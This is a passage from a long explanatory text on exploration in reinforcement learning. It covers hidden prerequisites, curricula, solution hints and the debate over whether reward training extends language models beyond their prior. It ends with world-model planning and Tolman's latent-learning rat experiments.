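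A learner can also estimate how much of its prediction error comes from chance and subtract that part from the bonus. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), a noisy television greatly reduced the number of states visited by a learner with an ordinary prediction-error bonus, but hardly affected a learner that made this correction.

A prerequisite that leaves no visible trace causes the opposite problem, because the learner sees nothing new after completing it. Suppose, for example, that the lever slides a hidden bolt. An R-max learner that tests each action once might open the chest in the first episode without pulling the lever, then pull the lever in the second episode and walk away. It has now tested all four actions it can distinguish and found no reward, so it has no reason to explore further. Brafman and Tennenholtz exclude this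 case by assuming that the learner always recognises which state it is in.

Remembering the last action is enough for this task, but if the important action could be any of the last 30, with two choices each time, there are more than a billion possible histories. Treating each history as a separate state again requires the exponential amount of exploration that optimism had avoided.

### Rewards that cost something to see

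Optimism corrects itself because the learner observes an action's reward and lowers its estimate if it was too high. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a case where this correction never happens. A corridor has a small coin at the left end, close to the start, and a large coin at the right end. The learner always receives the reward for a coin it takes, but observes that reward only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button.

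An optimistic learner assumes that both coins have the maximum value, so it takes the nearer one. It cannot observe the small reward, so it never lowers its estimate and takes the same coin in every episode. Pressing the button would reveal the mistake, but the learner expects only a penalty from pressing it because it already assumes that the coins are worth the maximum. Posterior sampling can fail for a similar reason. The best policy for any environment that the learner samples avoids the penalty for pressing the button.

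Pressing the button is useful only for the information it provides. Parisi and colleagues make the learner take such steps by separating exploration from estimated rewards. At each time step t, their algorithm finds the state-action pair the learner has tried least and the number of times N it has tried it. If log(t)/N is above a threshold, the learner takes a short route to that state and tries the action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, the learner explores at step 1,000 unless it has tried every pair at least 7 times. By step 1,000,000, that minimum has only doubled to 14, so the share of time spent exploring shrinks.

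They proved that this approach converges to the best policy if, among other conditions, the learner can get from any state to any other. But the learner has to keep returning to every state, including those that obviously have nothing to do with the reward. This is practical in the small environments they studied but not in a video game.

### What a novelty measure assumes

One objection to all these methods is that the designer's choice of what counts as new may already contain part of the answer. The clearest example is Go-Explore, whose score on Montezuma's Revenge rose about fortyfold when the researchers defined cells by the room, the level, the character's position and the keys it held. Nobody would include the keys without knowing that they matter in the game. The choice also affects novelty search, which solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs when Lehman and Stanley described each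 robot by its final position, but in only 11 when they used its final distance from the goal.

Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, adopt a definition of intrinsic motivation that requires the learner to have no prior knowledge of what its observations mean. Cells that single out keys do not meet that definition.

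Still, this knowledge is much weaker than knowing the prerequisite. A designer who decides that held objects matter doesn't need to know where the keys are, which doors to open or how to get past the traps. Rough measures can also work well. Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into grids of 24 sizes and treated all finishing points in the same square as identical. The coarsest grid had only four squares, yet across all sizes, 956 of 960 runs solved the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The version of Go-Explore without knowledge of the game treats screens as the same if they look alike when shrunk to a few greyscale pixels, and it still scored nine times as much as an average human player. Even for this version, the researchers originally chose the image size by testing many settings, though the 2021 version adjusts it automatically.

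In a large environment, the learner has to choose which differences between states count as new. Thirty light switches that do nothing give a room more than a billion states, and a learner that counts whole states gets a bonus for each one. If it counts each switch separately, it has only 60 switch positions to see and can soon move on to the lever. But it then gets no bonus for trying new combinations of switches, which it would need to do if a lock opened only for one particular combination. A learner that counts only its own position ignores whether the latch on the chest is up or down, so it gets no more of a bonus for pulling the lever than for walking past it.

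## Easier tasks, partial solutions and later starting points

If a learner almost never reaches the reward, the designer can use a curriculum, which trains the learner on easier versions of the task first. An easier version raises the chance of a first success, so the learner can practise the later steps. Once it has mastered them, the designer restores the original task, and the learner can use the reward to discover the earlier steps.

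In the lever task, the easier version is an episode that starts with the lever already pulled. With p = q = 0.01, success is a hundred times as likely from this starting point. As the agent learns to open the chest, the advantage of pulling the lever, q(1 − p), grows from about 0.01 to almost 1. In ordinary episodes, the agent then takes about 100 attempts to pull the lever for the first time, and that pull almost always leads to the reward.

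If half of the training episodes start after the pull, a learner that follows the exact gradient with a step size of 1 raises both probabilities to 0.5 in about 430 updates instead of 5,200. These easier episodes help p only indirectly, by raising q, because the learner does not pull the lever in them. In the room with the dish, they let a learner that starts at p = 0.1 and q = 0.02 pass q = 0.3 after about 100 updates instead of more than ten million. Like a better prior, the later starts leave the reward unchanged.

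### Learning a chain backwards

The saving grows with the number of steps. Ten locks in a row, each of which the learner opens with probability 0.2, take about ten million attempts from the beginning. If the learner instead starts in front of the last lock, masters it, and then starts one lock earlier each time, it waits five attempts for each lock, or 50 in total. Learning backwards thus replaces the product of the waits for the separate steps with their sum:

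1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ

This assumes that one success is enough to master a step. If the learner succeeds only 90% of the time on each lock it has practised, the total rises from 50 to about 84.

The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes an early method called learning from easy missions, which started the learner close to the goal and moved the start back one step at a time. The method estimated the distance to the goal from the goal's apparent size in the camera image.

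*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) generates the starting points automatically. One of its tasks is to place a ring on a peg with a robot arm. If the arm is rewarded for bringing the ring closer to the bottom of the peg, it learns to hold the ring beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top first. The method needs only one example of a finished state. It takes short sequences of random actions from that state to find nearby states, trains the learner to reach the goal from them, and keeps those from which the learner succeeds sometimes but not always. It then searches outwards from the states it kept in the same way.

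This requires a simulator that can start from any state, and moves that the learner can undo. In the lever example, the search would start from the open chest and have to close it and push the lever back. If the lever stays down once pulled, the search never reaches a state from before the pull. *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) adds that a biased set of starting points can slow the expansion or make the policy overfit.

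A recording of one success removes the need for reversible moves. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, started each episode from a state in such a recording, at first near the end. They moved the start earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the recorded score from that point on. In a simple test where one wrong action ends the episode, the number of training steps needed grew with the square of the length of the required action sequence instead of exponentially.

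On Montezuma's Revenge, Salimans and Chen's learner scored 74,500 points, more than the 71,500 in the recording, partly by collecting extra diamonds. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. The policy was fragile, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the previous action 25% of the time. The method also worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall. Salimans and Chen found that the learner benefited from the recording only when the starting point moved backwards gradually.

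### A graph search with no first success

Language models face a similar problem when every answer in a group fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model could not do the task. The engineers' remedy was an easier task, a curriculum, and a check before training that groups contain both successes and failures.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this situation with a search problem. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to give the path from the centre to the end of a particular branch. The hard graphs have degree 10 and path length 10, which means ten branches of ten nodes each. A model with 1.5 billion parameters never solved them before training. Four training methods left its success rate at zero:

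| Method | What it adds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | nothing beyond a score for the final answer | every answer scored zero |
| VinePPO | credit for each step, estimated from new attempts that start there | all the new attempts failed too |
| Progress Rewards | credit for each step, estimated from another policy's attempts | no credit at first; with stronger policies, the answers became gibberish |
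| Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning | an objective that encourages diverse answers | the answers became repeated characters, or stayed readable but wrong |

All four methods solved graphs with degree 3 and path length 3, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. The two methods that credit steps still failed on the hard graphs after about five times as much training.

A lack of successes does not fully explain why Progress Rewards failed. Prakash and Buvanesh tried estimating the step credit with two stronger models, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. This gave the learner non-zero credit for about 50% and 60% of its steps, but it still did not learn. They suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the learner. They also had to write their own versions of several methods, so the results do not settle how well those methods work.

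Adding easier graphs worked without any change to the algorithm. A model trained with Dr. GRPO on equal numbers of hard graphs and easier ones (degree 5, path length 5) solved about 85% of the hard graphs. Even a model trained only on the easier graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones.

Two other sets of easier graphs did not help. When the added graphs had degree 2 and path length 5, the model often tried only two branches before answering, which is enough for those graphs but not for graphs with ten branches. When the added graphs had degree 5 and path length 2, the model could find the answer by looking up a single connection, so it never learned to back out of a wrong branch. In both cases, the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half.

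The graphs of degree 5 and path length 5 were easy enough for the model to solve sometimes, but they still required it to follow a branch to its end, return and try another. This explanation fits the models' written reasoning, though it may be incomplete for the graphs with two branches. A model that searched two of ten branches without mistakes would find the target one time in five, which is enough to learn from. The model probably also made mistakes on the longer paths.

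A designer often cannot tell in advance which easier tasks teach the right behaviour. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore mixed all three easier sets with the hard graphs in equal parts, and the model learned to solve every kind. They tested only one model on this one type of problem, and the approach works only if the model sometimes solves the easier tasks.

### Gaps between difficulties

Mixing easy and hard problems can create a curriculum without a schedule, because the model learns the easier problems first. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed this for transformers on tasks that combine several operations in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. When difficulty rises smoothly, progress on one level makes the next one learnable, but a large gap in difficulty stalls training for a long time before it improves again.

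The order of the tasks may matter less than their range. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-to-hard training with random order on artificial reasoning tasks. With a fixed training budget, it found no consistent advantage to easy-to-hard order in either supervised or reinforcement learning. This does not contradict the graph results, where the improvement came from adding suitable tasks rather than sorting them.

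### The start of a solution as a hint

The designer can also keep the hard problem and supply part of its solution. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. For each problem, they tried openings of different lengths from a human-written solution and kept the shortest one that led the model to succeed. If none did, they used an opening of random length, shorter than a quarter of the solution.

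Half of the training prompts included this opening as a hint, with an instruction to build on it, and the other half contained only the problem. The model was rewarded for its final answer and was not trained to reproduce the hint. The table shows how often different models solved the same 256 problems without a hint.

| Training | One attempt | At least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
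| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard problems and hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard problems, hints and 1,000 easy ones | 14.0% | 36.4% |
| Imitation of the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Ordinary training on the hard problems helped considerably, so unlike the hard graphs, these problems were not completely out of reach. Adding hints increased the share solved in 16 attempts by almost 10 percentage points. It also raised the single-attempt success rate on HMMT 2025 competition problems from 31.0% to 37.8%.

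The harm from easy problems seems to conflict with the graph study. Qu and colleagues attribute the harm to interference, in which the model improves fastest on problems where it already earns rewards, and those changes can slow its progress on others. When they paired a hard problem with a closely related easy one, learning on the hard problem sped up slightly, while an unrelated problem about as easy slowed it greatly. The smaller graphs require the same search as the larger ones, but an easy mathematics problem may share little with a hard one. The advice to mix in everything is therefore safer when all the tasks use the same skill.

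Giving a model a hint is like starting it with the lever already pulled. The model learns what to do from that point on, but on prompts without a hint it still has to reach that point by itself. Qu and colleagues argue that reasoning models can do this more easily because they go back over earlier steps as they work. A model continuing from a hint therefore also practises from points nearer the beginning, which it can reach without help.

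To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them. This supports their explanation, because the model practised the ending just as much but had less chance to connect it to the beginning.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the hint's length during training so that about half of the attempts succeed, then gradually shortens the hint to nothing. At a success rate of 50%, all eight answers in a group get the same score in fewer than 1% of groups.

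Changing the form of the question is another way to get a first success. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts and rewrote them in easier formats with the same solution. The model answered more of the rewritten problems correctly, and after fine-tuning on its successful answers, it also did better on the original versions.

### A theory for tasks made of similar parts

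*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves how much a curriculum can save when a long task consists of shorter ones. The learner must predict the final state of a process with T steps. At every step, the same unknown rule determines the new state from the previous state and the next input. A simple case is adding a long list of numbers, where the state is the running total.

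The starting model can solve blocks of B steps with a reasonable probability, but rarely the whole task. Suppose the task has T = 100 steps, B = 10, and the model gets each block right one time in ten. It completes all ten blocks in one attempt out of ten billion. But if a checker can confirm the state at the end of each block, the learner can keep guessing until the first block is right, start the second from there, and so on. This takes an average of ten attempts per block, or 100 in total.

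The confirmed states turn one long problem into ten short ones to train on. Errors still accumulate when the learner puts its solutions together. To keep the total error below 25% over ten blocks, each block may fail at most 2.5% of the time. The algorithm reaches this accuracy by training several models, each with more weight on the blocks that earlier ones got wrong, and letting them vote. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of checks it needs is at most proportional to

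d/ε + (T/B) × d × C_ans + d × C_seq

where d measures the complexity of the possible rules and ε is the permitted error. The model's chance of reaching the right final state of a block is at least 1/C_ans, and its chance of getting every state in the block right is at least 1/C_seq. Both concern blocks of length B, so the starting policy needs good coverage only of short blocks. Training directly on the whole task requires coverage of all T steps, which can be exponentially worse.

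The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The process involves no chance and follows the same rule at every step.
- The current state contains everything the learner needs to continue.
- The checker can verify the result of any block, not just the final answer.

Hidden prerequisites often violate the last assumption. A checker that could confirm "the latch is now up" as the right intermediate result would already contain the information the learner lacks. The theorem also requires the starting model to have some chance of completing every block. If one block contains a step that the model takes with probability 0.001, C_seq is at least 1,000. The result therefore explains how a model can extend a skill it sometimes shows on short problems, but not how it can find a step it never tries.

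### Curricula and problems unsolved in 256 attempts

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether a curriculum lets models solve problems they had failed many times. They trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they sampled up to 256 answers per training problem to measure its difficulty, fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions from a teacher model, and then used group-relative training on a suitable range of problems.

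Their main measure was pass@256, the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Their method raised it by an average of 9.8 percentage points across the five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Before training, there were 538 cases in which a model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. The models could solve 226 of these after training, but 350 cases were then unsolved, so they must also have failed 38 that they had solved before. These counts are approximate, because one model's reported percentages imply that it started with 53 unsolved problems, not the 86 counted.

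The experiment is weak evidence for the curriculum itself, because Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher's solutions separately. A few dozen worked examples might supply a missing step, as a hundred examples did in the study of operations on digits. The training also did not always move from easy to hard, since one model started with only the problems it had never solved and finished with the full range. Two of the three tests contain only 30 problems each, so solving three more raises the score by 10 points. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time, so 256 failures do not show that success is impossible.

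### Who supplies the easier tasks

Each of these methods needs a source for the missing step. A designer who starts episodes with the lever pulled has already chosen the state that matters. The recording in Montezuma's Revenge and the human solutions in *POPE* contain the step even if nobody points it out. Smaller graphs are easy to produce because a program can generate them at any size, but few real tasks can be scaled down so easily.

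Some methods require less knowledge from the designer. If a simulator can start from random states, the designer doesn't need to know which one matters. In a room with thirty switches, half of all random starts have the right setting if only one switch affects the chest, but only about one in a billion does if all thirty affect it. Competition can also supply a series of tasks, as in hide-and-seek. *Composition-RL* (2026) automatically joins existing problems into harder ones and reports better results than training on the originals. This keeps a model from running out of difficult problems, but the new problems contain only steps that were already in the originals.

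The easier task may also teach a shortcut, as the graphs with two branches did. For example, if an easier format lists possible answers, a model can earn the reward by guessing. Starting after the pull has a similar risk when the latch is invisible, because the learner practises going straight to the chest. A neural network that cannot distinguish these episodes from ordinary ones may then go straight to the chest from the ordinary start too. If this lowers p from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first pull takes 10,000 ordinary episodes on average, as many as it took to find the reward without help.

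## Whether training takes language models beyond their prior

Researchers disagree about what a language model can learn from a reward for right answers alone, without hints, worked solutions or easier tasks. Some think the reward only makes the model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. Others think it can also lead the model to solutions that were out of its reach. Papers on the question usually call this training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program checks each answer.

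In the lever example, both sides agree that training can turn an occasional pull into a regular one. They disagree about whether training can get a model to pull the lever if it did not do so in any of several hundred attempts.

### What pass@k measures

Both sides measure a model's reach by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

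pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The score on a test is the average over its problems. With k = 1, it is the ordinary success rate.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and training raises this to 90% for the first problem but lowers it to zero for the second. Then pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

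A model that scores zero at pass@256 may still be able to solve the problem, since a solution with probability 0.001 per attempt appears in 256 attempts only about 23% of the time. After 256 failures, a researcher can say with 95% confidence only that the probability of success per attempt is below about 1.2%. Even after 8,192 failures, the upper bound is about 1 in 2,700.

Guessing also scores well when k is large. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would be right with probability 0.001 on each attempt, so it would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and nearly all of them within 8,192.

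### Better first attempts, narrower reach

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training by testing them on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a test of university-level science and mathematics, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

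Lucky guesses do not seem to explain why the original models overtook the trained ones. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 problems from a school mathematics test that it had solved, but in fewer than 5% of attempts. It had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. The original models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test.

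Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the original models, but their direct evidence for this is limited to two AIME problems. For each problem, they took 16 of a trained model's answers and found that the original model gave them high probabilities. This shows that those answers drew on reasoning the original model already had, but two problems are too few to show that training never produces new reasoning.

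Their sampling settings also make it risky to treat pass@k as a limit on what training can find. In their own training runs, they used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In tests, they used 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the total. If a model gives the token that begins "pull the lever" a probability of 0.001 and another token 0.999, a temperature of 0.6 lowers the first probability to about 0.00001, and the 95% rule then removes the token. The model would never sample this step in the test, however large k was, but would sample it about once in a thousand attempts during training at a temperature of 1.0.

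This does not explain why the original models overtook the trained ones. The original still overtook the trained model when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the original's.

By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did better at every k than the model it started from. This fits the gains Cai and colleagues obtained with a curriculum that included a teacher's solutions.

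### Problems gained and lost

A theoretical argument for the first view is that a model trained only on its own attempts cannot reinforce an answer whose probability is zero. But *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, never gives any token exactly zero. Every finite answer therefore has some probability that training can raise, although it may be far too small to matter. The argument does not establish how small a probability can be before training fails to find the answer.

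Wu and colleagues therefore counted the questions a model answered correctly at least once before training and those it answered correctly afterwards. Their main test case was ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time. ProRL used a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model, so the trained model could drift further from its starting point than a fixed reference would allow. ProRL's developers had argued that long training lets a model solve some problems that the original model fails even with extensive sampling. Four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*.

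With between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original had not, and failed 175 that the original had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics.

The largest improvements were in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's first version solved 96% of problems in one attempt, compared with 12% for the original model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting task, it solved 28% of problems in one attempt, compared with the original's 4%, but only 30% within 1,024 attempts, compared with the original's 40%.

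Some of the apparent losses may be problems that the original model solved only by lucky guesses. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 28 of 30 problems and the first ProRL model solved 25. Training had made the model's final answers much less varied, so it would hit the right number by accident less often. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false successes can affect the results with so many attempts.

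The losses also depend on the kind of training. With the same starting model and problems, supervised training raised pass@256 on Minerva from 63% to 67%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 55%. With one attempt, reinforcement learning did better, at 41% compared with 36%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can learn to solve new problems even when the total number it solves falls. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems. Before training, the model had failed 265 problems from other tests in all 256 attempts at each. After two passes through the training problems, it solved 70 of these at least once. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and failed 152 of the 711 problems it had solved before training.

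Some of these changes are due to chance. If a problem's success probability had stayed the same, a single success in two batches of 256 attempts would be equally likely to fall in either batch. With five successes, the chance that all of them fall in the later batch is about 3%. In each change, only one of the two batches contained correct answers, and the table counts the changes after 20 passes by how many that batch contained.

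| Correct answers in that batch | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

More than half of the new solutions are based on a single correct answer, and with 976 problems tested, three stronger cases could still be due to chance. The losses are harder to attribute to chance. But 68 of the 265 problems were solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints, which is better evidence that the model had learned to solve some of them.

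Chen and colleagues blame the losses on continued practice with problems that the model can already solve. Their training used eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which makes pass@256 practically 100%. More practice can help the model solve that problem more reliably, but it can barely raise pass@256, and the updates concentrate the model on fewer ways of solving problems.

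To test this, they updated a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and on the harder tests its pass@256 rose above the original model's. A model would learn nothing from such groups under group-relative training, but this version gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, which made that answer less likely. If the model had only two options at the lever, making "leave it alone" less likely would make pulling more likely. But with thousands of possible continuations, the freed probability could go to almost any of them. Some of these problems were also already within the model's reach, since a problem that it solves 5% of the time still produces eight failures in a row 66% of the time.

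The researchers' full method gives most weight to problems with no successes and none to those with four or more out of eight. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53% to 63%, a gain of three problems out of 30. Its clearest benefit was preventing losses on the two larger tests outside the training distribution, where ordinary training lost 8 to 10 points and the full method matched the original model or exceeded it by only 0.2 points.

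### Changes inside the model

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for new abilities in the internal activity of a model with about a billion parameters, at 13 checkpoints of its training on school mathematics. They planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's activations. For the main type of mistake, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By contrast, a similar classifier applied at the final answer could tell early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93.

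Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it reasoned. Their evidence is too narrow for such a general conclusion. The first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so any earlier change would not appear. The model's pass@256 was already 94.5% on the 128 problems used for this measure, so a new ability could show on only seven of them. By the end, the model solved three more problems, net of any losses. Recognising an arithmetic mistake is also different from knowing when to take a missing step.

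*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports larger internal changes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity down into separate features, to find features that became more associated with reasoning during training. Training on problems that the model had failed to solve in eight attempts strengthened 35 features that training on easier problems did not. Another 5 features strengthened only with training on easy problems, and 4 only with training on medium ones.

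These features did not make the model better at mathematics. The model scored 65.0% on a standard mathematics test after training on the hard problems, compared with 72.2% after training on all the problems. Some of the features that grew were associated with geometry labels and typesetting commands. One possible explanation is that the model was rewarded for lucky answers. In one geometry problem, it wrote only "40" and received the full reward. A new internal feature may reflect a shortcut, so its growth does not show that the model has discovered a necessary step.

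### New steps built from known ones

Nobody knows exactly which solutions an ordinary language model's training data contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The language's rules replace single letters with strings, and the model also learned to apply them backwards, one at a time. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" contracts first to "bc" and then to "a".

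In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had to reduce a long string to a target letter. It received a reward if its output had the right format and ended with that letter. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution was too long for the output limit, so the model had to combine steps, for instance by directly contracting "bae" to "a". The original training data contained no combined steps.

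Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 of 16 problems at five levels of difficulty, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After training, it could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. The researchers checked the model's steps against the rules and found that it first became better at single contractions, then began to discover valid combinations, and later reused them.

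This is good evidence that training can enable a model to produce complete solutions that the original model hardly ever produces. But the model could have gained this ability without learning from any problem on which every attempt failed. Training used only the three easier levels, and 60% of its problems were short enough to solve one step at a time. Successes on these easier levels could strengthen the parts of a solution to a harder problem, much as the smaller graphs did in the graph-search study.

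Comparing successes with failures also helped. The researchers trained another model to imitate its own successful attempts, and it improved faster at first but then plateaued. It had also learned many invalid steps, because successful attempts can contain them. In group-relative training, a step becomes more likely if it appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures. Suppose an invalid step appears in one of two successes and five of six failures. Imitating the successes would reinforce the step, while the group comparison would make it less likely.

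Combined steps emerged readily only if the model's earlier training had contained many contractions in a row. A control model that saw about as many contractions overall, but fewer in succession, did much worse.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in the existing language model Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logical circuits. After supervised training on single steps, the model rarely solved circuits that were too long for the output limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 such circuits at each of four levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. It also correctly applied one kind of shortcut in 7 of 9 circuits, although training had neither demonstrated nor required it.

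### A step the model can take but does not take

Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each necessary step when told to. If it can do both, training mainly makes it succeed more often. If it can perform each step but rarely produces a complete solution, the difficulty is in combining the steps. If it cannot perform one of the steps, it has to learn that step.

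Suppose a model always pulls the lever when asked and opens the chest 90% of the time after a pull. Without being asked, it pulls the lever with probability 0.001. Qu measures the skills by the weakest step, which gives 0.9, but the probability of a complete solution is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. Starting the model after the pull would raise its success rate to 0.9, so almost all the difficulty lies in taking the first step at the right moment.

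Training might still solve this without help. In 1,000 groups of eight attempts, about seven groups would contain a success. But a model that pulled the lever unprompted only once in a million attempts would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once in those 8,000 attempts. Both models would do equally well on tests of the separate skills, and both would usually score zero at pass@256, but only the first has a realistic chance of learning the step.

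Telling either model to "pull the lever first" would remove the difficulty, and a few examples that include the pull might do the same. A model that cannot pull the lever at all would need to be trained to pull it before such help could work. Knowing whether a model has the skill helps a designer decide what to do more than knowing whether training creates new abilities. But Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that testing each skill separately predicts the outcome of training better than measuring only complete solutions.

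The model's earlier training may also explain some of the conflicting results. Qu cites a 2026 study by Bansal and colleagues in which applying reinforcement learning directly to partly pre-trained models improved their success at large k, while the usual sequence of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning mainly made existing successes more frequent.

### A software-repair run that stopped learning

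Tasks that require many actions give a model more opportunities to omit a necessary step. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which the model must fix real software bugs while working within a whole code repository. The first run collapsed. Five further versions made training stable, but the model still did not learn to solve the tasks.

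When a model receives some reward but its share of solved tasks does not rise, Verma recommends first checking whether the task is within the model's reach and how sparse the reward is. Stabilising the updates cannot help much if the model almost never completes a repair.

Verma switched to on-policy distillation, in which the model makes its own attempts and a stronger teacher model gives feedback on each token, so the model can learn even from failed attempts. The missing information comes from the teacher, as it does with worked solutions. Verma used only one or a few graphics processors, so the original failure doesn't show that larger models would fail too.

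The same book reports more success with a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to search for information over several turns. The model collapsed when it was rewarded only for the overlap between its answer and the correct one, but not when the reward had several components. Because searching and repairing software differ in many other ways, the comparison does not show that the reward caused the difference in results between the two tasks.

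Yue and colleagues suggest that interaction over several turns could help models go beyond what they already know. In their tests, a model wrote its whole answer without receiving new information, but a model repairing software can run a test and read the error message. Similarly, if the chest displayed "locked until the lever is pulled", a model that had never pulled the lever unprompted could read the message and pull it on its next turn.

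## Working out the prerequisite from a model of the world

A learner that knew how the room worked could also pull the lever without any message. This is the most serious objection to the idea that a learner will not discover a step until a reward follows it. Policy gradient learners and simple Q-learners keep no record of what their actions do to the room. A learner with such a record, called a world model, can use it to work out how to reach a reward it has never received.

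Suppose that the learner can see the latch, and that the chest contains nothing yet. The learner tries things for a while, earns no reward, and records what happens:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | pull the lever | latch up |
| start | leave the lever | latch down |
| latch up | try the chest | chest open |
| latch down | try the chest | chest still shut |

Someone then puts a coin in the chest and tells the learner that an open chest is now worth 1. The learner can plan backwards through the table. If an open chest is worth 1, so is having the latch up, and so is pulling the lever. Leaving the lever alone is worth 0. In the next episode, the learner pulls the lever and opens the chest, although it has never received a reward for either action. A policy gradient learner with p = q = 0.01 would still need 10,000 episodes on average for its first success, because it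 learned nothing from the unrewarded episodes.

A world model also lets the learner combine things it saw in different episodes. Suppose ten locks hang side by side on the chest, and the learner opens each with probability 0.2 per episode. It opens all ten in the same episode about once in ten million episodes, but it takes about 14 episodes on average to see every lock open at least once. If it knows that the chest needs all ten open, it can then open them all in one episode. This does not work if each lock is behind the one before it, because the learner cannot see how the later locks work until it has opened the earlier ones.

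### Rats in a maze

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether rats learn this way. They put hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions once a day and counted how often each rat entered a blind alley. One group found food at the end every day, and another never did. A third group found no food until the eleventh day.

The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never did improved only a little. For the first ten days, the third group made about as many errors as the rats that never found food. On the twelfth day, after a single meal in the maze, its errors fell to about the level of the rats that always had. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the learning doesn't show until the animal has a reason to use it.

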